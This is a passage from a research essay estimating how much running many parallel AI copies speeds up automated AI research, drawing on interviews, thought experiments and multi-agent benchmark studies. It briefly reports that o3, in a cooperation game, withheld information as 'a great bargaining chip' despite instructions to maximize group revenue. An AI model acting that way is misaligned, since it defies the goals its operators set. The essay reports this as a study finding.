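The researchers mostly expected experiments to be the bottleneck. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more thinking wouldn't make an enormous difference. Smaller experiments would help only up to a point, because some methods work only in large models. Another researcher pointed out that robotics depends on data from the physical world, which arrives much more slowly than the copies could think.

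A few comments were about parallel work. One researcher worried that the work might be hard to divide and that the copies might "create more work for each other", for example by having to review each other's code. But another thought that AI workers might coordinate better than people do, since executives in human companies can hold up information and employees sometimes pursue projects of doubtful value. Neither researcher quantified the effect.

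### Why the separate gains come to more than the total

The direct estimates of overall progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When Forethought instead combined the same five people's estimates of the separate gains at the same imagined company, the geometric mean was 14, almost three times as high. By comparison, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.75 in Forethought's model would change the speed-up by a factor of only 2.1.

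Part of the gap comes from multiplying figures that don't measure the same thing. Most of the separate estimates referred to time spent on experiments, not the whole project. If experiments take half of a project's time and become ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. The gains also overlap. Some researchers counted a badly chosen question as a kind of bug, so "no bugs" and "better design" could both include the time saved by dropping the same useless experiment.

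The list also contained only gains. The interviewers asked elsewhere about bottlenecks, but didn't go through possible losses one by one, such as duplicated experiments, time spent reading other copies' results, or improvements that don't work together. Going through a list of gains reminds people of benefits they had overlooked, and a matching list of losses might have brought the total back down.

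The average of 14 also depends heavily on Researcher 3. If Forethought used the middle of that researcher's range to calculate it, the other four have a geometric mean of only about 4. For Researchers 1 and 5, the separate gains come to less than some of their own direct estimates. The direct figure of 5 is therefore the better summary of what the group expected, though five people recruited through professional contacts can't represent the field. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

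Their starting point, AI research as it was in early 2024, is also out of date, because AI now writes most of the code at leading companies. Some of the speed-up they imagined from full automation may already have happened, so multiplying today's pace by 5 could count those gains twice.

### The slow corporation argument

Researchers may have a better idea of how a shortage of staff or time would hurt them than of how hundreds of thousands of tireless colleagues would help, since they have never worked at a company like that. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use this intuition to estimate the effect of automation by comparing three imaginary companies.

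| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median for leading AI companies | A mix, as if a leading company had expanded rapidly | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

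AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which everyone thinks 50 times as fast. The table gives AutomatedCorp fewer chips because they run for 50 years, so total computing is the same for all three companies. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore the practical difficulty of fitting a long training run into SlowCorp's single week.

They then ask how long NormalCorp would need to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. They guess at most about a tenth of a year, which means that having less time, fewer people and no outstanding researchers reduces SlowCorp's progress by at least a factor of ten. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp reverses these changes and adds an even larger increase in staff. They infer that this move should speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about 20-fold.

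In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a shorter version of the argument. They expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers thought a tenth as fast. But these are different changes, and an estimate of λ depends on the difference between their effects. With Forethought's values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for the labour share, having a tenth as many researchers would halve the pace of progress, while having researchers think a tenth as fast would cut it by a factor of 3.2.

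### Does a gain mirror a loss?

The argument assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts. To defend this, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as humans, whose researchers are only as good as the median human researcher, and who have about as much compute as humans do. An ordinary human company would look to these aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. They might doubt that thinking 50 times as fast would help much, and they would be wrong if SlowCorp really is far behind NormalCorp. Unless we have reason to think that extra labour stops being useful at about the human level, we shouldn't expect much less from our own speed-up.

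This is a good reply to the assumption that human companies happen to have just the right amount of labour, but it is less convincing against the view that returns diminish gradually at every level. On that view, the aliens' gain could be larger than ours without anything special happening at the human level.

Greenblatt and Lifland partly allow for this by making the increase in staff much larger than the cut. They use an exponent of 0.7 for the fivefold cut and 0.3 for the 50-fold increase, so each change amounts to a factor of a little over 3. Because this match depends on an assumption about λ, the thought experiment can't be independent evidence for that assumption.

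Compute could also make losses larger than gains. Greenblatt and Lifland compare research to growing wheat: a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would produce much less, but one with a hundred times as much water might produce hardly any more. A company that has balanced its spending on staff and chips could be in a similar position. Suppose progress depends on labour and compute in such a way that each is hard to replace with the other:

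pace = 2 × labour × compute / (labour + compute)

If both inputs start at 1, cutting labour to a tenth slows progress by a factor of 5.5, while multiplying it by ten speeds progress up by a factor of only 1.8. In the equation Forethought uses, both changes would alter the speed of progress by the same factor.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the balance is so delicate, because the compute used for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 and 2025 and remained useful throughout. One commenter objected that progress may depend on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which hasn't grown nearly as much. Greenblatt replied that a company could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments near that size. He estimated that using a thousandth of the training compute would set the company back by a little over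 four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research went much faster. The commenter agreed this was plausible.

### A company that had time to adapt

Another commenter objected that AI companies have adapted their methods to the staff and chips they have. NormalCorp has 2,500 chips for each researcher, while SlowCorp has 625,000. If SlowCorp appeared today, its staff would have little idea how to use so many chips in a week, and the company would probably fail. But if AI research had always had few researchers and abundant chips, companies would have developed different methods, perhaps automating more of the testing and designing training runs that finish in a day.

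The commenter still expected an adapted SlowCorp to be slower than NormalCorp, but couldn't guess by how much. The objection weakens the argument for a tenfold speed-up because part of the slowdown people imagine at SlowCorp comes from using unsuitable methods. NormalCorp doesn't have that problem, so it wouldn't gain from removing it. The growth in compute since AlexNet doesn't refute the objection, because the field had more than a decade to adjust.

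AutomatedCorp would also have to adjust, since it has only one chip per researcher on the table's timescale, but its researchers would have 50 years' worth of thinking to do so. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust the estimate of ten, but it doesn't show that the true speed-up would be small.

### A thousand groups with the same ideas

One commenter objected that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might have the same 20 insights 50 times each. The commenter also expected the work of managing and combining their research to grow faster than the number of groups, and thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one.

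If one group would have found one insight, then 1,000 groups finding 20 implies a λ of 0.43, which is a familiar value even though the example sounds extreme. Greenblatt replied that even with λ at 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would be worth as much as having the original workers work about five times as fast. AutomatedCorp's staff also think 50 times as fast and are more capable, and duplication between groups wouldn't remove those advantages.

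The reply is right about the total speed-up. With a labour share of 0.5, thinking 50 times as fast would speed up progress about 7-fold even if the extra staff contributed nothing. Adding 50 times as many staff would raise this to about 15-fold if λ is 0.4, or 28-fold if λ is 0.7. Duplication could therefore explain most of the difference between a cautious estimate and an optimistic one, but the speed-up would still be large.

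Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the AI researchers' thinking is as varied as that of a human group. Someone who expects copies to have the same ideas should expect a smaller gain from the extra researchers.

### What a combined estimate can tell a forecaster

The interviews and the slow corporation argument both estimate a joint effect. In the version of the equation that applies λ to labour alone, and with compute held fixed:

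speed-up = (quality gain × speed gain × headcount gain^λ)^α

A single estimate of the speed-up can't determine λ, because α and the value of better researchers are also uncertain. Forethought's interviews remove the uncertainty about quality by assuming that every copy is as able as the person it replaces, but α is still uncertain. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of all AI progress, so it doubles the interview results to estimate the speed-up of software progress. The means of 5 and 14 become 10 and 28. The table shows the λ that each would imply for 30 copies at 30 times human speed.

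| Labour share, α | λ if software speeds up 10 times | λ if software speeds up 28 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

A modest change in the labour share changes the penalty implied by λ from fairly mild to extremely severe. The researchers may not have had this equation in mind, so the table shows how little we can infer about λ from their answers, and its values are not reliable estimates.

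Asking about compute separately could help to estimate α, but the results so far are not very consistent. Forethought reports that the *AI 2027* forecasters asked AI researchers about working with a tenth of their compute, and the researchers expected to make 40% slower progress. That implies a labour share of about 0.78 in the equation. Thinking 30 times as fast would then speed up software 14-fold without any extra copies, which is more than the 10-fold gain that the five interviews imply for speed and copies together. Either the two groups of researchers disagree, or a tenfold cut in compute is a poor guide to what happens when labour grows 900-fold.

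If 10 is a reasonable guess for how many times faster software would progress with 30 fast copies of everyone, a forecaster can still use that combined estimate directly as the initial speed-up. Reducing it again for parallelization or scarce compute would be a mistake, because the researchers had already considered those limits.

### Recent interviews and a workshop

Larger studies published in 2026 haven't estimated λ. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

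Field and colleagues don't include duplication or coordination among the main constraints. This is only weak evidence that the penalty is small, because the interviews covered many other subjects and didn't ask people to compare more copies with faster ones. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and two thought the hard part of having ideas was telling good ones from bad. If those two are right, extra copies would add little by producing more ideas unless they could also judge them.

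Experts can also disagree about the speed-up for reasons unrelated to λ. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Some participants expected automation to speed up more and more of the research process. Others expected the remaining human tasks to limit progress, or new tasks to appear that only humans could do. The participants reached no consensus on whether AI progress would accelerate or level off.

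Toner and colleagues also warn that new evidence may not settle the dispute. When AI systems fail at a task, one side sees a lasting bottleneck and the other sees a temporary software problem. Anyone surveying experts about λ should therefore tell all respondents to assume full automation, as Forethought's interviewers did, and then change only one thing at a time.

### Questions that would isolate λ

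The most useful question would ask researchers to trade speed against headcount:

*A company has 1,000 AI researchers. It can double the speed at which they all think, or hire more researchers of the same ability who think at the normal speed. How many researchers would it need in total for the two options to produce equally fast progress? Total experiment compute is the same in both cases.*

If the answer is N, then λ is log(2) / log(N/1,000). The labour share cancels out because both companies have the same compute and end up with the same effective labour.

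| Researchers needed to match 1,000 at double speed | Implied λ |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 0.76 |
| 3,200 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 |
| 32,000 | 0.20 |

Faster researchers would spend more of their time waiting for experiments, which would make speed look less valuable and the estimate of λ too high. The question could avoid this by giving the faster company half as many chips that each run twice as fast, so that total compute stays the same but every experiment finishes in half the time. Asking experts both versions would show how much the waiting affects their estimates.

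Many researchers may find it easier to answer from their own experience of projects:

*Ten people finish a research project in two years. How many equally able people would have been needed from the start to finish it in one year, with the same total amount of experiment compute?*

The same formula applies, with 10 in place of 1,000. An answer of 20 implies a λ of 1, and an answer of 40 implies 0.5. Some people may answer that no number would be enough, which would suggest that the project's serial depth sets the limit. A rushed project may have a lower λ than a whole research programme, so the survey should also include a question about a company's overall progress.

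Interviewers should repeat the questions for larger companies and larger changes. If 3,000 researchers would match 1,000 working at double speed, a constant λ implies that 9,000 would match 1,000 working at four times the speed. Someone who answers 20,000 rather than 9,000 expects λ to fall as the company grows. For a forecast of AI copies, the most useful answers would be about growth on a similar scale, such as from 5,000 researchers to 150,000.

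## Measuring the penalty with groups of AI agents

Research teams made up of AI agents are much easier to test at different sizes than human teams. Researchers can give the same task to one, ten or a hundred agents running the same model, and repeat the test as often as they can afford. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Their results show which kinds of work agents can share, but few can be used to calculate λ, because most of the tests measured how well a team did the task rather than how quickly it finished.

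### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicated, and the system just joined their answers together. In a centralized team, one agent directed the rest. In a decentralized team, the agents discussed the problem with one another. A hybrid team had both a director and discussion. Every team had the same tools, instructions and total budget of reasoning tokens as the single agent, so each member of a team of three had about a third of the budget.

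| Type of task | Success rate of one agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

A financial question often splits into parts that agents can research separately, such as a company's official filings, news about it and the effect on its operations. The planning tasks don't split this way. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

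If three agents with a third of the budget each succeed as often as one agent with all of it, and they work at the same time, they could finish in a third of the time, which would mean a λ of 1. With equal total budgets, using a team instead of a single agent changed the success rate by −0.3% on average across all tasks and kinds of team. But agents in a team often wait for one another, and the main outcome was success, not elapsed time. Centralized teams took an average of 27.7 turns of reasoning, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

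The budgets may not have been equal in practice either. Kim and colleagues report that single agents and centralized teams had almost the same success rates, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used more tokens.

The way a team is organized also affects how mistakes spread. Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the agents' work that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. The figure is lower for centralized teams because a director can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures measure the extra work that errors caused. The effect on results was much smaller, with independent teams failing 63% of tasks and single agents failing 53%.

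Teams also tended to help less when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only six sets of tasks. If it holds, measurements of λ on tasks that are easy for a model will underestimate λ for research, where most attempts fail.

### The cost of talking

Communication can take up much more of the budget as a team grows. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), between one and eight copies of a model discussed a question for three rounds. The copies spoke in turn, and each read everything that came before. If a copy rereads all the earlier messages each time it speaks, a group of four writes 12 messages and reads 66, counting repeats, while a group of eight writes 24 and reads 276. Doubling the group roughly quadruples the reading, which is why token use grew with the square of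 the number of copies.

With the larger models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the number of agents grew (an inverted U). On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B answered 61% of questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Li and colleagues padded every conversation in this test to the same length, so longer texts can't explain the decline. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, and the gap between four and eight agents is four answers out of 51. The agents also spoke one at a time, so the experiment shows whether discussion improves answers but reveals little about parallel work.

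*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested Brooks's law with larger teams. One to 32 agents built eight web applications, and the study counted the tokens they used. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while the total rose throughout. Wu and colleagues treat eight as the most efficient size, but splitting a fixed job among more agents lowers the tokens per agent even if the team uses more tokens in total.

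One way to interpret this pattern is with a simple model in which the application itself takes W tokens and communication in a team of n agents takes c × n² tokens. Each agent then uses W/n + cn tokens, which is lowest when the two terms are equal. If that happens at eight agents, the team uses as many tokens for communication as for the application. If the agents all write at the same speed and never wait, eight finish about four times as fast as one, and a ninth slows the project down. The average λ from one agent to eight would be 0.67, but the local λ at eight would be zero. Wu and colleagues don't report speed or quality by team size, so these values come from the model's assumptions, not their data.

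*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) did measure output over a fixed period. Its agents play office workers who each hold some of 100 pieces of information and need four particular pieces to complete a task. They can ask colleagues for missing pieces and share their own without losing anything. Every agent always has two tasks to work on, and the game lasts 20 rounds. The table compares groups of ten and twenty agents and adds the λ that each comparison implies.

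| Model | Tasks completed by 10 agents | Tasks completed by 20 agents | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | 1.19 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 1.09 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 293 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 108 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | −0.05 |
| A program that plays perfectly | 204 | 400 | 0.97 |

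Some of these values are very uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for 20 copies of GPT-5-mini runs from about 71 to 172 tasks. More importantly, the number of tasks grew in proportion to the number of agents, and no agent's work could duplicate another's. The game therefore resembles a company that gives each new employee a separate project, where λ should be close to 1.

Most of the losses came from agents that failed to ask for information or to share it. OpenAI's o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it had instructions to maximize the group's revenue and gained nothing by holding back. A small bonus for sharing almost tripled o3's output with ten agents. At least part of the coordination penalty therefore depends on how developers train and instruct their models, which is easier to change than human habits.

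Yadav and colleagues also report that the share of ready tasks that agents submitted fell steeply in the larger groups, from 95% to 47% for o3-mini. But the 47% equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for 20 agents, so it does not measure the share of ready tasks submitted. Measured against the maximum, completed tasks fell only slightly, from 51% in groups of ten to 47% in groups of 20.

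### Teams of up to 100 agents

The closest test so far to a group of AI researchers comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Up to 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, had 12 hours for each of 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips, improving a machine learning method, and translating a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Each copy had its own computing environment and could check its score at any time.

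Adding more agents that worked separately soon brought smaller gains. When Wang and colleagues kept only the best result, 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 agents did. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 is 2.5 above, so going from ten agents to 100 adds less than going from one to ten.

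Agents did much better when they could share results on a forum. On a task of classifying items in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points, the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten with a forum averaged 79.0. The agents labelled their posts with tags such as WIN and FAIL, so others could quickly see what had already been tried. In one task, after one agent began announcing experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates started doing the same, which can prevent duplication.

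Sharing can also make a team too uniform. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues tried larger teams on four tasks, and a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The evidence for a decline is limited, since each size above ten had only one to five runs. The forum's index also listed only new and unread posts for the two largest sizes, so part of the decline may come from a forum that wasn't designed for so many agents.

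Putting one agent in charge made teams perform worse on all three tasks with available results, although it had helped with financial analysis in the earlier study. This may be because Wang and colleagues gave agents an automatic score for every attempt. A manager's checks add little when the score already reveals mistakes, and the workers still have to wait for instructions.

The network task is another case in which a fast agent should start afresh when it gets stuck. A single agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve, and even separate six-hour attempts beat twelve-hour ones at equal cost. Two agents sharing a forum for six hours scored about five points higher than one agent running for twelve, also at equal cost. That seems to contradict the argument that one fast researcher can always match a team, but a fast researcher could also make separate attempts.

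Of these five studies, only one set out to keep total compute the same as the team grew.

| Study | Team sizes | Total compute as the team grows | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 9 | Equal budgets, though actual use may have differed | Success rate |
| Li and colleagues | 1 to 8 | Grows with the square of team size | Accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 to 32 | Grows | Tokens used |
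| Yadav and colleagues | 10 and 20 | Grows | Tasks completed in 20 rounds |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 to 100 | Grows in proportion to team size | Best score in 12 hours |

### Why a score is not an exponent

The value of λ calculated from the scores of small and large teams depends heavily on the scoring scale. On the proof task, single agents averaged 3.5 points out of 100 and teams of ten averaged 23.2. If every point takes the same effort, λ is 0.82.

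One of the chip-code tasks gives a very different estimate of λ. Single agents made the code 3.6 times as fast on average, and teams of ten made it 6.7 times as fast. In the idea production function, progress is proportional growth, so results should be compared by how many times the speed doubled. It doubled about 1.8 times for one agent and 2.8 times for ten, which implies a λ of only 0.17. This is probably too low, because the teams spent part of their time trying to improve code that was already fast. The estimate therefore mixes the parallel exponent with the difficulty exponent, β.

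Each agent also had its own computing environment, so both exponents describe the effect of increasing labour and compute together. A company that adds AI copies to a fixed stock of chips should expect smaller gains than these exponents imply.

### Laboratories that share their papers

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested something more like a small research field, in which automated laboratories, each a group of agents, could publish papers in a shared archive and read one another's. The laboratories looked for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small model, to solve 500 mathematics problems. A single laboratory wrote 40 papers, consulting five earlier ones from the archive each time, and raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%.

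Running three laboratories in parallel cost about $280, compared with $92 for one. The three reached milestones sooner and finished at about 79.8% accuracy, but some of their work was redundant. A laboratory can't learn from another laboratory's paper until it is published, so two may test the same idea at the same time.

The final scores are weak evidence about λ. The three laboratories improved accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the single laboratory by 8.0, which would give an exponent of 0.17. But chance could easily produce this difference, which amounts to only eight problems out of 500. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so gains should shrink as it nears that limit, however many laboratories take part. The time needed to reach each milestone is more informative. If three laboratories reached the same accuracy in half the time, for example, the exponent would be 0.63. A reliable estimate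 would require many repetitions, since a single lucky idea can lead a laboratory to reach a milestone early.

### Proofs by dozens of agents

Much larger projects have succeeded since then. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Martin reports that dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In October Axiom Math, an AI company, announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff did the work in 24 days and found mostly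 minor errors in the published arguments.

This kind of work is unusually easy to divide. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had a plan to follow and were less likely to spend weeks on an approach that could never work. Once an intermediate result has been stated precisely, one agent can prove it while another uses it to prove the next. Agents can therefore work on a chain of ten results at the same time, even though the results depend on one another logically. If one of the statements is wrong, some of the later work is lost, but agents can often repair it.

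Checking and combining the work also takes little effort. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so agents don't have to review one another's reasoning, and a mistake in one part can't spread unnoticed to the rest. The tests with smaller teams fit this explanation. Of the 12 tasks that Wang and colleagues used, the one based on a formal proof gained the most from collaboration. The best of ten teams scored 54.8 on average, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0.

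AI research has fewer of these advantages, because researchers have to wait for training runs and don't know which ideas will work or whether two improvements will combine.

Even for proofs, calculating λ from a finished project requires a comparison at another team size. Suppose 50 agents wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Then λ is 1 if one agent would have needed 550 days, but 0.56 if one agent would have needed only 100. Comparing the two projects doesn't help, because they involved different theorems, companies and tools. Companies are also more likely to publicize a project that succeeded than one in which a large team of agents got in one another's way.

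### A direct experiment

Trammell suggests giving the same well-defined problem to increasing numbers of agents and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. His example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. From May 2024 to April 2026, contestants reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest is suitable because it has a single measure of progress, training runs are short, and some of the discoveries have proved useful in much larger models.

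An experiment could use groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies of the same model. Every group would start from the same record and work for the same period, perhaps a day. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked agents to reproduce 19 of the contest's records, and an agent's run took about ten hours on average. Researchers would repeat the test perhaps ten times at each size and plot the average gain against the number of agents on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line is the exponent.

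The table shows two sets of invented results. Each local exponent covers the step from the row above.

| Agents | Gain in speed, case A | Local exponent, case A | Gain in speed, case B | Local exponent, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | | 0.50% | |
| 4 | 0.87% | 0.40 | 1.00% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.52% | 0.40 | 1.50% | 0.29 |
| 64 | 2.64% | 0.40 | 1.60% | 0.05 |

In case A, a constant exponent of 0.4 describes every step. In case B, a single line through all four points has a slope of 0.28, which hides that the last 48 agents added almost nothing. Testing at least four group sizes makes it possible to tell these cases apart, ideally with a group of 256 agents as well.

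The gains will be small, so random variation matters. In July 2026, METR published the results of six runs in which single agents spent up to $10,000 each over five days. The two best models were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. Two older models appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions.

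False gains of this kind would bias the experiment in favour of large groups. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions of the program, and 64 agents might produce tens of thousands. The more versions a group tries, the faster its luckiest one will seem, even if none is truly better. The experimenters would therefore have to run every winning program many more times before counting its gain. METR did at least 40 more runs of each solution that seemed to make progress.

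They should also choose a starting record that is newer than the model's training data. When METR started agents from an older record, it found signs that the agents already knew some of the later improvements. An agent that remembers an improvement doesn't need colleagues to help find it, and 64 agents that remember the same improvements would look like an extreme case of duplication.

### Separating parallel returns from rising difficulty

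If improvements get harder to find, comparing groups over a fixed period makes the exponent look too low, because large groups use up the easy improvements early and spend the rest of the day on harder ones.

Timing how long each group takes to reach the same milestone avoids this problem. In the idea production function, the time needed to move from one level of technology to another is a fixed amount, which depends on β and the two levels, divided by S^p. When one group's time is divided by another's, the fixed amount cancels:

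p = log(time for one agent / time for n agents) / log(n)

If one agent takes 20 hours to make training 0.5% faster and 16 agents take five hours, p is 0.5, whatever the value of β. The milestone has to be easy enough for a single agent to reach. If some runs never reach it, leaving them out would make small groups look faster than they are.

The speedrun's history suggests that β is small on this problem, at least for people. METR asked two leading contestants about six of their contributions, which had taken about 140 hours and improved speed by 9.8%. It also had an AI model estimate the effort behind the other contributions, then scaled up those estimates because they were too low for the six known cases. This gave about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost per 1% stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and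 a half, which implies a β close to zero.

METR estimates the total effort at about 1,650 hours, but this leaves out around 500 hours that one of the two contestants spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. It also leaves out the work behind published papers that contestants drew on. These omissions affect the estimate of β less than the estimate of total effort, unless they grew or shrank over time.

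We can't calculate λ from the estimate, because it adds up hours of work regardless of how many people were working at once. But we can use it to judge how much a group of agents achieved. If 16 agents made training 3% faster in a day, they would have done the equivalent of about 48 hours of human work, or $7,500 worth.

Agents may face rising difficulty even where people don't. METR compares them to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They quickly find some improvements, mostly by adjusting settings, and then slow down. Running such an agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the second run finds the same improvements as the first. A group of 64 agents might find everything the model can find in the first few hours and make no useful progress for the rest of the day. The slowdown would then reflect the limits of the model's ability, and a more capable model might have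 a much higher exponent on the same problem.

### Holding experiment compute fixed

METR gave each agent four machines with eight H100s each. Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so giving every agent in a large group its own machines would be expensive. It would also measure the wrong penalty for a forecast in which chips are scarce.

The alternative is to give every group four machines, whatever its size. A training run at the record where METR started takes about 86 seconds, so four machines can complete at most about 4,000 runs a day. A single agent could use all of those runs, while each agent in a group of 64 would get about 63. One agent probably can't make good use of 4,000 runs, so the first few extra agents may help a lot by using idle chips, but later ones would compete for them. The slope measured this way is the combined exponent, p.

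A second version of the experiment increases the number of machines along with the number of agents, which gives the combined return to both inputs. Suppose the slope is 0.3 with fixed machines and 0.8 when both grow. If λ applies to labour alone, these results imply a labour share of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6. If λ applies to all inputs, they imply a labour share of 0.375 and a λ of 0.8.

Experimenters could isolate the penalty on labour alone by measuring how many agents at normal speed match four agents at double speed on the same machines. Surveys can only collect experts' guesses at this number. Each training run takes less than two minutes, so waiting for runs to finish would distort the result less than usual.

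*AutoScientists* (2026) controlled for compute in a way that takes fewer resources. It compared a system of agent teams with a single agent by number of experiments instead of by time, on a similar problem where each experiment was a five-minute training run on one H100. The teams had the better result from the tenth experiment onwards, so they seem to have chosen their experiments better. But one comparison between two different systems can't show how much the number of agents contributed.

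Based on the costs of a $10,000 run with 80% going to experiments, four machines cost about $1,600 a day and one agent's thinking about $400 a day. Ten repetitions at each of the four sizes would take 40 days of the machines and 850 agent-days, for a total of roughly $400,000, most of it for the groups of 64. An AI company could easily afford this, and a smaller organization could save money by using a cheaper model or repeating the largest size fewer times.

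### Could past improvements have come at the same time?

Trammell's second proposal uses the record of past discoveries. If two improvements work equally well in either order, two teams could have found them at the same time, but if the second works only once the first is in place, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

One way to test this is to add each improvement on its own to an old version of the program. Suppose ten improvements each make the old version 2% faster. If they are independent, all ten together should make it about 22% faster. If an improvement makes the current program 3% faster but doesn't speed up the old one, it depends on a change made in between. The 64 records from number 19 to number 82 form 2,016 pairs. Testing every pair eight times would take about a week on four machines, though agents or people would first have to adapt each change to versions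 of the program it wasn't written for.

The results would form a web of dependencies, and the maximum speedup from adding researchers would again be the total work divided by the work in the longest chain. If there were 60 improvements that took 20 hours each, a group could work at most five times as fast as one researcher if the longest chain contained 12 improvements, and at most 20 times as fast if it contained three.

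These limits could be wrong in either direction. An improvement may work on its own even though nobody would have thought of it without seeing an earlier one succeed, in which case the test would find less serial depth than there was. On the other hand, an improvement that depends on an earlier one may have had an alternative that didn't, and a larger community might have found it.

The record also leaves out failures. Both contestants METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Because many people can test different ideas at once, counting the failures would increase the total work more than the length of the chain, which would raise the limit on useful parallel effort. But if researchers learn from each failure what to try next, some failures belong in the chain too.

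## Adjusting human estimates for AI copies

Even a perfect estimate of λ for human teams wouldn't transfer directly to AI copies. Some of the things that slow human fields as they grow don't affect copies, but copies are more likely to think alike. For each difference, a forecaster needs to know how large its effect is and whether the human estimate includes that effect at all, because correcting for a loss that was never included makes the estimate worse.

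### Rising salaries and falling ability

After a reviewer suggested that the penalty in his 2023 model was too mild, Davidson gave two reasons to expect a smaller penalty for AI than for human researchers. When a field grows, employers have to pay more to attract researchers, and the newcomers tend to be less able. Both effects can look like a parallelization penalty, but neither applies to a company that runs more copies of a model.

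The salary effect matters only for studies that measure research by spending, where it could be very large. With GATE's exponent of 0.35, doubling the budget buys only 27% more labour. A true λ of 0.6 would then appear as 0.21, close to the average of about 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found in patent studies. This may be one reason they found higher values in studies that measured research by labour.

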